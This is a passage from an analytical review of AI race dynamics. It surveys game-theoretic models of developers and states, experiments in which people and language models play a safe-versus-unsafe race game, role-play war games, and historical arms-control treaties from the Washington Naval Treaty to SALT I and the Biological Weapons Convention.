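Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord doesn't limit speed, so each company still gains as much from hurrying as before. If the audits led every company to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, the chance of catastrophe in a race would fall to 53.6%, but the companies would use some of the extra safety to go faster, raising capability research to 75% of computing power. The calculation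 shows the limits of safety spending without a speed limit, but not how well the audits would work, because the model doesn't include auditors.

In Gan's model, complete openness slows the companies as much as a common rule does. If every company published its capability findings immediately, they would all advance together, so no company could get ahead by doing more research, and each would bear the full danger of its own contribution. In practice, companies would publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals would read the results. Gan also considers only the danger that AI systems escape control. Publishing could help people misuse the technology, and that harm might outweigh the benefit.

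### Enough time to respond

Gan expects a voluntary pledge on speed to fail because each company would gain by breaking it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep such an agreement without a regulator. The results differ mainly because companies in Gan's model choose one research share for the whole takeoff, so they can't respond to a breach by speeding up. His result is a good guide to pledges that nobody monitors, or to takeoffs too short for a response, but it probably understates what companies could achieve if they saw breaches quickly.

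Gan's companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), considers two countries that have agreed to pause while one is ahead. If the follower secretly resumes, the leader needs time to detect the breach and more time to restart its own work. To keep its lead, it must do both before the follower catches up, unless the agreed pause ends first. But computing power continues to grow while both countries comply, so with each month that passes, the follower could close the same gap faster, leaving the leader less time to detect a breach and respond.

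Suppose research capacity doubles every year, as in Gan's main model, and the follower would need eight months to catch up when the pause begins. A year later, it would need only about four and a half months. If detection and restarting together take six months, the leader is safe at the start of the pause but not a year later. A lasting agreement therefore needs inspections that get faster over time, an earlier restart date, or other safeguards.

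### Two models of states that reach opposite conclusions

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper first released in December 2025, argues that even the prospect of ruin won't stop a race between states. The first state to deploy AGI pays a cost *I*. With probability *π* the system is safe and the state wins a prize *V*. Otherwise a catastrophe costs both states *D*. If the winner takes everything, the two payoffs are:

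- for the state that deploys first, *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- for the other state, −(1 − *π*)*D*.

The expected cost of catastrophe is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Leading is better whenever *V* is above *I*/*π*, however terrible the catastrophe. But deployment has a positive expected value only when *V* is above (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", because a state there deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so.

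If *π* is 0.5, *I* is 1 and *D* is 10, the region runs from a prize of 2 to a prize of 12. With a prize of 8, the first state to deploy expects −2 and the other expects −5, so each would rather go first. A worse catastrophe makes the region larger, and if *D* is 100, it runs from 2 to 102. Kapelko (2026) notes in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* that the region exists in a winner-takes-all race whenever there is any expected damage.

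Fear of a catastrophe can even speed up the race, because a state that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's has an extra reason to deploy first. That reason grows with the size of the catastrophe. Both states can believe their own system is the safer one, though at most one can be right. If the state in the example gives its own system a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's 40%, it prefers to lead no matter how small the prize is.

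Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion about superintelligence in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). In their model, each of two states chooses once between racing and pausing. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its system. A state that pauses can still win, and its system is then safe. Winning safely is worth 1, and a loss of control carries a penalty of *C*. In a winner-takes-all race, losing to a safe rival is worth 0.

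Roussel and colleagues' formulas give two thresholds for *C* when two states are equally capable and technological uncertainty is at the level used in their first example. If *C* is below about 1.6, both states race. If it is above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. Between these values, each state does what it expects the other to do. Roussel and colleagues call this middle case the world of trust.

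If the gap in capability is so large that the leading state would win 88% of races in which both states made the same choice, the leader pauses against a racing rival once *C* exceeds about 1.4. But the trailing state keeps racing against a pausing leader until *C* exceeds about 3.6. Between those values the leader pauses and the trailing state races, so the trailing state is again the obstacle to an agreement, as in Armstrong's model.

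The two models disagree mainly because they differ on what can happen when a state holds back. In Tan's model, the rival then deploys, which carries the same risk of catastrophe as deploying first. Roussel and colleagues allow both states to pause, which removes the risk. Tan's assumption that the winner takes everything matters less, because Roussel and colleagues find room for a mutual pause even under that assumption.

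Adding that option to Tan's example gives each state 0 if neither deploys. With a prize of 8, each state now prefers to hold back if its rival does (0 is better than −2) and to deploy first if its rival would otherwise deploy (−2 is better than −5). The suicide region is therefore an assurance game in which neither state expects the other to hold back. Tan accepts that states can cooperate before a race begins, but argues that his model describes a race already under way, in which each state assumes the other will accelerate. The problem is harder above the suicide region, when the prize exceeds 12, because each state would deploy even if it trusted its rival to wait.

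Both models rely on assumptions that make their conclusions too easy to reach. Tan assumes that the rival will certainly deploy, so waiting can't help. Roussel and colleagues assume that a state can pause and still win a perfectly safe superintelligence, so all a state loses by pausing is its chance of beating a racing rival. A real moratorium would also postpone the benefits. As evidence that governments increasingly fear a loss of control, Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls and new safety institutes, mainly from 2023 and 2024. These show growing concern, but not how any government weighs a catastrophe against victory. Two of the paper's seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

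### When transparency helps

Public knowledge of capabilities can make a race more dangerous in Armstrong's model, but it makes restraint easier in Fudenberg and Koh's. The results differ because teams get this information at different times. Armstrong's teams get it just before their only decision, when they can only adjust their precautions. Roussel and colleagues expect uncertainty about relative capability to help in their single-decision model too, but they have not tested this.

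The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also observe capabilities, but continually. A firm that sees an unexpected jump knows that its rival has stopped pacing, and it still has time to race in return. Because each firm knows this in advance, it has less reason to break the agreement. Transparency therefore helps when it exposes a breach early enough to make the breach unprofitable. It can still do harm when it shows a state or company that it is about to lose and has no time to catch up.

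Tan describes both effects in one race. If a state learns from monitoring that its rival can't deploy AGI for a long time, it can stop worrying about being overtaken and concentrate on safety. Near the end, the weaker state may learn that its rival is about to win and deploy an unsafe system in desperation. Tan doesn't model this change formally, but it follows from the winner-takes-all assumption, since a state that expects to lose everything has little reason to be cautious.

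Even in a model where firms can respond, faster information isn't always better. In an earlier model, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can stop developing but never restart. When the danger is high enough, each prefers to stop if its rival will stop too. If both firms are known to be rational and each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past a certain level of capability, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will follow. If each firm learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes, because a firm that stopped would fall too far behind before its rival noticed.

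When each firm suspects that the other might never stop, whatever happens, faster news can keep both from stopping. It makes waiting for proof that the rival has stopped less risky, so both firms may wait. In one of the paper's examples, disaster is more likely than not within a year of racing, and each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news of a stop takes more than about 28 months on average to arrive, the firms can still agree to stop at the same time. If it takes between about seven and 28 months, they always race to disaster. If it takes less than seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile.

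These results favour agreements between developers in which inspections begin well before anyone is close to winning and inspectors report breaches quickly. They also suggest that inspections alone may not be enough at the end of a race. Tan recommends combining them with a guarantee that the loser shares in the prize. In the example with a prize of 8, guaranteeing the loser about 45% of the prize makes following the better choice for a state that would otherwise deploy first.

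## Experiments with people and AI models playing race games

The formal models assume that developers work out their best choice and then make it. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han observed what people chose. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 340 completed the experiment. Each participant played a company in a race against one other participant. Participants received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5 that depended partly on how they and their rivals played.

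### The rules and a short race

In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Each player also earns 1 point if both choose Safe and 2 points if both choose Unsafe. If they choose differently, the Unsafe player gets 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it ends with probability 0.2, so it lasts nine rounds on average and nobody knows which will be the last. The player who is ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and players who tie get 50 each.

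Unsafe choices can hurt players only at the end, when one who wins or ties may suffer a setback and lose every point from the race. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. A player who loses the race can't suffer a setback, however often they chose Unsafe.

Here is a possible five-round race with a maximum risk of 60%. The steps and points are running totals:

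| Round | A chooses | B chooses | A's steps | B's steps | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsafe | Safe | 1.5 | 1 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | Safe | Unsafe | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 4 | 4 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 4 | Safe | Safe | 5 | 5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 5 | Unsafe | Safe | 6.5 | 6 | 8.4 | 6.6 |

A wins by half a step. Because A chose Unsafe in three of the five rounds, A has a 36% chance of a setback, which would leave A with nothing. Without a setback, A ends with 108.4 points, so A's average result is about 69 points. B keeps 6.6 points. If B had also chosen Unsafe in the last round, the two would have tied and each would have averaged about 37 points.

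If players had to be either safe throughout or unsafe throughout, the 60% and 90% versions would be assurance games, and being unsafe would always score better in the 10% version. But players can also choose Unsafe in the first round and then copy their opponent's previous move. Against someone who is always safe, this wins the race by half a step. Over nine rounds with a maximum risk of 60%, the player has a less than 7% chance of a setback and can expect about 103 points, compared with 59 for being safe throughout and sharing the prize. A player who is always safe is therefore easy to exploit in all three versions.

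### What people chose

After the first round, participants chose Unsafe 58% of the time on average. They chose it 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% when it was 60% or 90%. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han had registered a prediction that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they found practically no difference.

The two researchers added the 10% version after seeing that the first participants did not behave as their model had predicted. People chose Unsafe somewhat more often in this version, by about a third of a standard deviation. But this group was recruited later, and 69% of it was South African, compared with 23% of the group in the 60% version. When the researchers adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, they could no longer clearly distinguish the difference from chance, so it is uncertain whether the size of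 the risk affected people's choices.

Attitude to risk didn't predict participants' choices either. Before the race, each participant picked one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. Those who picked the riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe in the race. This was the second registered prediction to fail. The result makes it less likely that the unsafe play came mainly from people who enjoy gambling, though a single choice between gambles is a crude measure of attitude to risk.

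After these two null results, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns and found that the clearest was people's tendency to follow their opponents. In one analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. People who chose Unsafe in the first round were also more likely to do so later, although this link was weaker when the analysis accounted for how the race had developed.

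These patterns are less certain than a confirmed prediction because the researchers found them by exploring the data. The effect of the opponent's last choice is also less than half as large, and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, in the type of analysis they had registered in advance, which allows some pairs to be more unsafe overall than others.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the study's title suggests. If both players had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about a third higher for each step a player was behind. That result is barely statistically significant, and it is no longer significant when the analysis leaves out players' first choices. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimate is in the opposite direction, with those who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again, possibly because Unsafe choices put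 players ahead and so habitual risk-takers are common among the leaders. This could hide a real effect of falling behind, but the experiment can't show whether it does, because the researchers didn't assign anyone to lead or trail.

A larger limitation is that every participant had a rival. Without a comparison group that developed the technology alone, the experiment can't show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition. It does show how people behave within a race, and it suggests that they respond more to each other than to the stated risk.

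### How far the players resemble companies

The players risked a few pounds and played against one anonymous opponent for a few minutes. A frontier developer has several rivals, uncertain information about their capabilities, and a reputation to protect with customers and regulators. It also answers to investors, who may push it to take more risk or less. The experiment therefore can't show how often real developers would act unsafely, although the players' tendency to respond to an unsafe choice with one of their own might carry over to developers.

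The risk in the game is also private, whereas many people fear a disaster that would hit everyone. In the 90% version, Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that the best strategy is to start with Safe and then copy the opponent. One reason is that this keeps a player half a step behind a reckless opponent, where a setback is impossible. Shared harm would remove that protection, because a company can't escape a shared disaster by coming second. But it might also make players more careful, because their choices could ruin someone else.

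The players knew more about each other than companies do. After every round, each saw the other's choice, progress, points and accumulated risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, seeing this kind of information promptly helps firms sustain restraint, but these players still chose Unsafe more than half the time. They couldn't talk, make promises or agree on penalties. They could punish an unsafe opponent only by choosing Unsafe themselves, which the opponent could easily mistake for aggression.

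### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game. Their main comparison covers seven models: GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano from OpenAI, three Gemini Flash models from Google, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic. Each model played against copies of itself. Fernández Domingos and Han worked on this study too.

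In the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. People chose it 56% of the time, and the Gemini models between 73% and 83%. Most of the models also kept to a narrow range of behaviour. When Pham and colleagues sorted the races of people and models into eleven common patterns, people's races included all eleven. Every Claude Opus 5 race fell into one of two patterns, and in each of these both players began by choosing Safe.

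Some AI models responded to risk much more strongly than people did. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. Gemini 3 Flash went from 100% Unsafe to 54% over the same range. In a simulation by Fernández Domingos and Han, players copy whichever strategies earn most, and at the main settings unsafe play falls from 98% to 2% as the maximum risk rises from 60% to 90%. People's unsafe play did not fall between those two levels, so formal models that assume everyone finds the best reply may predict people's behavior poorly.

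An AI model may resemble people on average and still play differently. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe almost as often as people did, but the opponent's last choice supplied only 7% of the predictive information about its next move, compared with 48% for people. These percentages are rough because the prediction method did little better than guessing for either.

Pham and colleagues varied the instructions they gave the models, describing the company's executive as having one of six levels of appetite for risk. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. The models may simply have followed the description, so this doesn't mean that they have strong attitudes to risk themselves.

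The researchers also ran 180 races with three, four or five players, using only the two OpenAI models. In Armstrong's model, extra teams usually increase the danger, but neither language model became steadily less safe as the number of players grew:

| Model | Three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

The figures are the share of Unsafe choices. They don't isolate the effect of group size, because adding players also changed the points available in each round. GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, choosing Unsafe 33% of the time in last place and 20% in the lead. With the bolder descriptions of the executive, it chose Unsafe more often in the lead than in last place. Pham and colleagues suspect this is because a model that often chooses Unsafe tends to take the lead.

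It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. In a separate test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and the expected payoff only 17%. That test didn't cover the seven models in the main comparison, some of which are far more capable. Still, a model can give a valid answer in every round without following the race, so the models' play is poor evidence about how companies run by people would behave.

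### Role-play exercises in which players can negotiate

Role-play exercises let players take actions that the laboratory game rules out, such as proposing a treaty or sabotaging a rival. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* draws on 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, which ran between September 2020 and July 2024 and took almost 200 hours in total. Players usually form four teams, which represent two governments and two technology companies.

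In each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among possible AI technologies, without knowing what the others have chosen. A facilitator then works out the combined results. The policy actions are open-ended, but they draw on a budget and on scores for a team's soft power, hard power and cyber power. A full game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), and its creators find in-person sessions more instructive than the online version.

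TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game played in Paris by 12 former government officials, academics and AI researchers. Within about an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China to slow Chinese AI development. The moderator told the players that this had made China more likely to invade Taiwan, where the most advanced chip factories are. The American team's attempt to protect its lead had increased the danger to everyone, as in a security dilemma.

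International agreements came up repeatedly in the 43 games, as did challenges to their robustness. The facilitators concluded that races were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial to reducing catastrophic risk. They also said that companies' interests were difficult to align with national ones, that cybersecurity was critical, and that an unexpected crisis could change the course of AI development.

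However, these conclusions come from a structured interview with three senior facilitators about what they remembered and learned. Facilitators also decide what happens after each action, so if they believe races end badly, races in the game are likely to end badly. One of the game's two stated purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. The exercises are therefore more useful for finding moves a formal model might miss than for estimating how often real rivals would cooperate.

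RAND, an American research organisation, runs shorter exercises in which participants advise the US president during a crisis. RAND's Rich Girven counts 52 sessions in a year, which covered nine scenarios and took more than 1,400 hours of players' time. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six sessions of one scenario. Participants first learn that China is starting a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then announces that it has reached a threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government for support.

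Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American development or hindering China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Predd and colleagues also found that people who expected a lasting advantage for the first country to build AGI favoured a more aggressive response. All the participants faced the same rival and the same news, so rivalry alone can't explain why their advice differed. Their views of the danger and of the value of winning also mattered, as in the formal models. But everyone in the exercise advised the American side, so no Chinese team could accept or reject an offer of restraint.

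None of these studies measures the effect of communication or binding agreements. The players in the laboratory game had neither, and Fernández Domingos and Han leave commitments, monitoring and coordinated slowdowns to later experiments. Players of Intelligence Rising could make agreements, but the facilitators didn't compare their games with otherwise similar games in which agreements were impossible. A direct test would randomly assign pairs to play the same race with or without a chance to talk, and with or without a penalty for breaking a promise.

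## Arms races between states and the treaties that limited them

Unlike the players in the laboratory race, governments can talk, sign agreements, inspect each other and retaliate years later. Several times in the twentieth century, rival states agreed to limit weapons that each thought it might need against the other. The treaty texts show what negotiators managed to define and what they left out.

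### A race against missiles that did not exist

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence agencies had almost no sources inside the Soviet missile programme, so they guessed how many missiles would follow. Greg Thielmann, a former American diplomat, writes in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* that in late 1957 the CIA expected 100 Soviet ICBMs by 1960 and the US Air Force expected 500. The Soviet Union had deployed two by the end of 1960.

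The agencies' joint forecast in their 1959 series was the U.S. Intelligence Board's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*. They revised it in the U.S. Intelligence Board's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), which they completed that September. These are the numbers of launchers they thought the Soviet Union had or would have:

| Year | 1959 series, joint view | 1959 series, Air Force | September 1961, joint view | September 1961, Air Force |
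|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 10–25 | about 50 |
| 1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 75–125 | about 250 |

Day reports in *Of myths and missiles* that four missiles were actually deployed. The earlier joint forecast for 1961 was therefore 35 to 50 times the real number, and even the corrected forecast was more than double it.

The error came largely from the analysts' method. They had few missiles to observe, so they estimated how many the Soviet Union would need to destroy American bomber bases and missile sites, and then judged how hard its leaders would try to build them. By 1961 the analysts had concluded, more accurately, that the Soviet Union had deployed only a few of its cumbersome first missiles while it developed a smaller model. The Air Force still disagreed, partly because it thought Soviet foreign policy was too aggressive for a country with so few missiles.

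Several people also gained from high estimates of Soviet missile numbers. Bird and Bird note in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a history for the CIA, that the most exaggerated estimates came from the service whose budget stood to benefit. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the supposed gap in 1960, although, as Day shows, the head of the CIA had briefed him on Soviet missiles that July. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing missiles and told his son that what mattered was that Americans believed in Soviet power. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) concludes that the estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. The agency had its own reputation to protect, but the way the politicians acted supports that conclusion.

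Spy satellites settled the argument over how many missiles the Soviet Union had. The first successful one, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs of the country than all 24 flights by American spy planes. Analysts needed wide coverage because they could rule out additional missile sites only by photographing every likely location. As long as parts of Siberia remained unseen, Air Force generals could claim that the missiles analysts hadn't found were there.

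The American build-up continued after accurate information ended the scare. The United States had about 40 ICBMs in 1961 and 1,054 by 1967, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. The false estimate helps explain why the race accelerated, but not why it continued for six years after the correction.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger lies in a long period when states can't tell how capable their rivals are, and that a faster, more transparent race might therefore be safer. The missile gap supports her concern about ambiguity but gives little support to her remedy, since building faster did nothing to resolve the ambiguity and the Americans resolved it through closer surveillance. Karl Mueller, another contributor, advises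 the leading country not to oversell the military potential of artificial general intelligence to an insecure rival. He adds that companies have strong reasons to oversell it, because bold predictions attract investors.

### Battleships by ratio, cruisers without limit

After the First World War, Britain, Japan and the United States each planned large new fleets that none of them could easily afford. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the three countries stop building battleships and scrap many of those they had. He listed the ships to be scrapped by name. Roger Dingman, a historian writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, describes the 90 days of bargaining that followed.

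The result, which the British government published as the Foreign Office's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1924), gave each country a total tonnage for its capital ships, the largest warships:

| Country | Tons | Ships of the maximum size |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 15 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 15 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 9 |
| France | 175,000 | 5 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 5 |

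The first three totals are in the ratio 5:5:3. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun with a bore wider than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions nobody could start building one for ten years. The United States agreed to dispose of 13 ships it was still building, although it could turn two into aircraft carriers.

Japan's admirals wanted at least 70% of the American tonnage, and the treaty gave them 60%. Their government accepted this because the other two powers promised in return not to build new fortifications or naval bases on most of their Pacific islands. An American fleet would then have to fight far from any base where it could refuel and repair, so Japan's smaller fleet would be at less of a disadvantage in its own waters. American codebreakers were also reading Japan's telegrams, which confirmed press reports that Tokyo would settle for 60%.

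For its ratio to work, the treaty had to define what each navy was counting. It defined a capital ship as any warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried a gun wider than 8 inches. It also had to define how to measure displacement, because a ship weighs more when its tanks are full. Naval Gazing (2018) explains that the obvious solution was to include some fraction of the fuel and supplies, but the United States objected. The negotiators settled on "standard displacement", the weight of a ship with its crew, ammunition and food aboard but no fuel. A navy that had to cross the Pacific could therefore carry more fuel without counting it against its tonnage limit.

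The treaty created no inspectors, but it required each government to tell the others when it began a replacement ship, how large the ship would be and when it was finished. Hiding a battleship would have been difficult, since the replacement schedule allowed about three years to build one. A rival that noticed a secret ship even a year late would have had time to start its own. Secretly building a battleship would therefore have given a cheater much less of a head start than the hidden work in Fudenberg and Koh's model of AI companies.

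The treaty limited the size of smaller warships but not their number. A cruiser could displace up to 10,000 tons and carry 8-inch guns, and the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty* notes that countries could build as many as they liked. Nearly every navy soon began building ships of this type, according to Open Road Media, the publisher of a history of them. Navies built up to the limit because a smaller cruiser would be at a disadvantage against a rival's largest permitted one, and a larger ship would count as a capital ship. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931) described a race among the other naval powers in which the United States at first took little part.

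The treaty still had benefits despite this competition. Dingman finds that countries scrapped their battleships as promised and cut their naval budgets, and a cruiser cost far less than a battleship. But cruisers were hard to limit later. The Geneva conference of 1927 failed. The British wanted many cruisers, the Americans disagreed with them about size and guns, and the Japanese wanted a better ratio than they had accepted for battleships.

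In London in 1930, the three powers compromised by bargaining over the pace of construction. Japan would get little more than 60% of American strength in heavy cruisers, but the United States would not finish the last of its own until 1938, so Japan would still have 72.2% of American strength in 1935. This nearly satisfied Japan for several years and eventually gave the Americans their ratio. The arrangement is a useful precedent for AI negotiators because it shows that rivals who disagree about a final limit may still be able to agree on how quickly each approaches it.

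Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi needed the emperor's help to overrule the Japanese navy and accept the compromise, and a gunman shot him soon after he won approval for the treaty. The treaty's opponents then drove its supporters out of the navy's senior posts. In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice required to end the Washington treaty, and in January 1936 its delegates walked out of another conference in London after Britain and the United States refused them an equal fleet.

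### Missiles with more than one warhead

By the late 1960s the Soviet Union was catching up with the United States in missiles, and in November 1969 the two began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. These produced two agreements in May 1972, together known as SALT I. One restricted missile defences, and the other, the *Interim Agreement* (1972), froze the number of offensive missile launchers for five years.

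The two sides counted launchers because satellites could photograph them. An ICBM of that period sat in a concrete silo that took months to build. Under the agreement, each country checked the other with its "national technical means", chiefly satellites, and neither could interfere with the other's or deliberately conceal launchers. Neither had to let foreign inspectors into its military bases, which the Soviet Union had long resisted.

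The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* reports that the agreement limited the United States to 1,054 missile silos and the Soviet Union to 1,618. The Soviet Union could also have more launchers on submarines, 950 to the United States' 710. The United States accepted lower limits because it was ahead in bombers and warheads, which the agreement did not limit.

Satellite images can't show how many warheads a missile carries. The United States and the Soviet Union were both working on missiles with several warheads that could each be aimed at a different target, known as MIRVs. The encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties* puts the Americans five years ahead. By 1975 they had placed missiles with three warheads in 550 of their 1,054 silos, which roughly doubled the number of warheads to 2,154 without adding any silos.

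The agreement deliberately left American work on multiple warheads unrestricted. *Special SALT Brief* (1972), a set of American briefing notes from the month of the signing, presents it as an advantage that the agreement would interrupt Soviet programmes without affecting this work. The notes also acknowledge that Congress would not have paid for the full missile defence system that the United States was agreeing to limit. Each government gave up what it valued less or could not have had anyway, and kept what it most wanted to build.

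The same notes argue that the fair comparison is with having no agreement at all, and that argument has merit. The Soviet Union had been adding about 200 ICBMs a year, and at that rate it would have had another 1,000 by the time the freeze expired. The agreement moved the competition from launchers to warheads, but an unrestricted race could have produced more of both.

Vague terms also caused disputes. The agreement barred either country from converting silos for light missiles into silos for heavy ones, but the Soviet delegation refused to define "heavy", so the Americans recorded their own definition in a unilateral statement. When the Soviet Union later deployed a missile much larger than its old light ones, American critics accused it of cheating, but it had not broken any rule it had accepted. Askell and colleagues expect vague agreements between AI companies to cause the same problem.

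### A ban nobody could check and a plan nobody could start

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, was more ambitious than SALT I because it banned a whole class of weapons instead of limiting their number. The same germs and fermentation tanks can serve a vaccine factory or a weapons plant, so whether a laboratory breaks the ban depends largely on what its owners intend. The convention provided no inspectors. A government that suspected a breach could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

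Western governments accepted these terms partly because they thought germ weapons added little to the strength of a country that had nuclear weapons. The United States had already unilaterally renounced its germ weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. The full size of the programme became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989.

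Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, later said he had assumed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their former weapons sites in December 1991. If his colleagues shared that assumption, the Soviet Union was like a player in the assurance game who expects the other to defect, and inspections two decades earlier might have corrected the mistake. But Soviet leaders may have wanted a weapon that their rival had given up, in which case reassurance would have changed nothing. Alibek's testimony can't settle this, because he had spent years making illegal weapons and so had good reason to say he thought the Americans were making them too.

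The Baruch Plan failed at an earlier stage. In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority own or control all dangerous nuclear activities, with the right to inspect any country. Once the system of control was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and work out the controls afterwards.

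Either order of steps would have put nearly all the early risk on one side. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its laboratories and uranium mines to foreigners and abandoned its own bomb project while the United States still had its weapons. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its only advantage before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building a bomb. The two sides also disagreed over Baruch's demand that no country be able to veto the punishment of violators. In December the UN's atomic commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it had no effect without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

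The dispute over sequence is only part of the explanation. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build the bomb in August 1945, and he might have rejected any plan that left him without one. Still, negotiators can sometimes solve a problem of sequence by dividing the exchange into small steps, so that neither side ever gives up much more than the other. That is much harder when only one side has bombs, and only a handful of them.

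### Conditions for a limit that holds

Governments kept to the limits on battleships and silos for years. Those limits shared four features that the two failures mostly lacked. They applied to objects that people could count. Rivals could check the count without much help from the country they were checking. The parties either had similar forces or accepted a ratio that made up for the difference. Each government could bind the people who built the weapons.

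Governments can usually stop buying warships, but private shipyards also built them for foreign customers. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty therefore covered ships built "within the jurisdiction of" each party, including those for navies outside the treaty, and it forbade the parties to sell or give away their own warships. Militaries proved harder to bind than shipyards. Civilian leaders in Washington, London and Tokyo overruled their admirals in 1922, but by 1936 nobody in Tokyo dared to do so.

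These conditions make agreement possible, but they don't make states want it. In 1936 battleships were as easy to count as they had been in 1922, and the negotiators had fourteen years of experience with the definitions. Dingman attributes the collapse to changes in politics and economics. In the 1920s, leaders thought cutting military budgets would bring prosperity, but by the mid-1930s they thought government spending would, even on warships. Japan had also come to treat an equal fleet as a matter of status. Britain, Japan and the United States were rivals in both years, so rivalry alone doesn't explain why they made the agreement or why it ended.

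The four conditions are more useful as a list of questions that negotiators on AI would have to answer than as a general law. They come from a handful of cases, and anyone who looks for common features after the fact will find some.

### How well the comparison fits AI

The governments that signed the Washington Naval Treaty saved money by limiting their navies, whereas frontier AI developers are private companies that lose revenue if they slow down. A government can still forbid companies under its jurisdiction to train certain models, as the treaty forbade shipyards to build certain ships. But it would be restricting a growing civilian industry, so its legislators would hear from that industry's customers and shareholders as well as from generals.

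AI capability is also harder to count than weapons because it has no agreed unit. Officials could count specialised chips and data centres, but developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same chips, much as the United States fitted more warheads into the same silos. Officials also have less time, because a company can train a new model in months, whereas a navy needed about three years to build a battleship.

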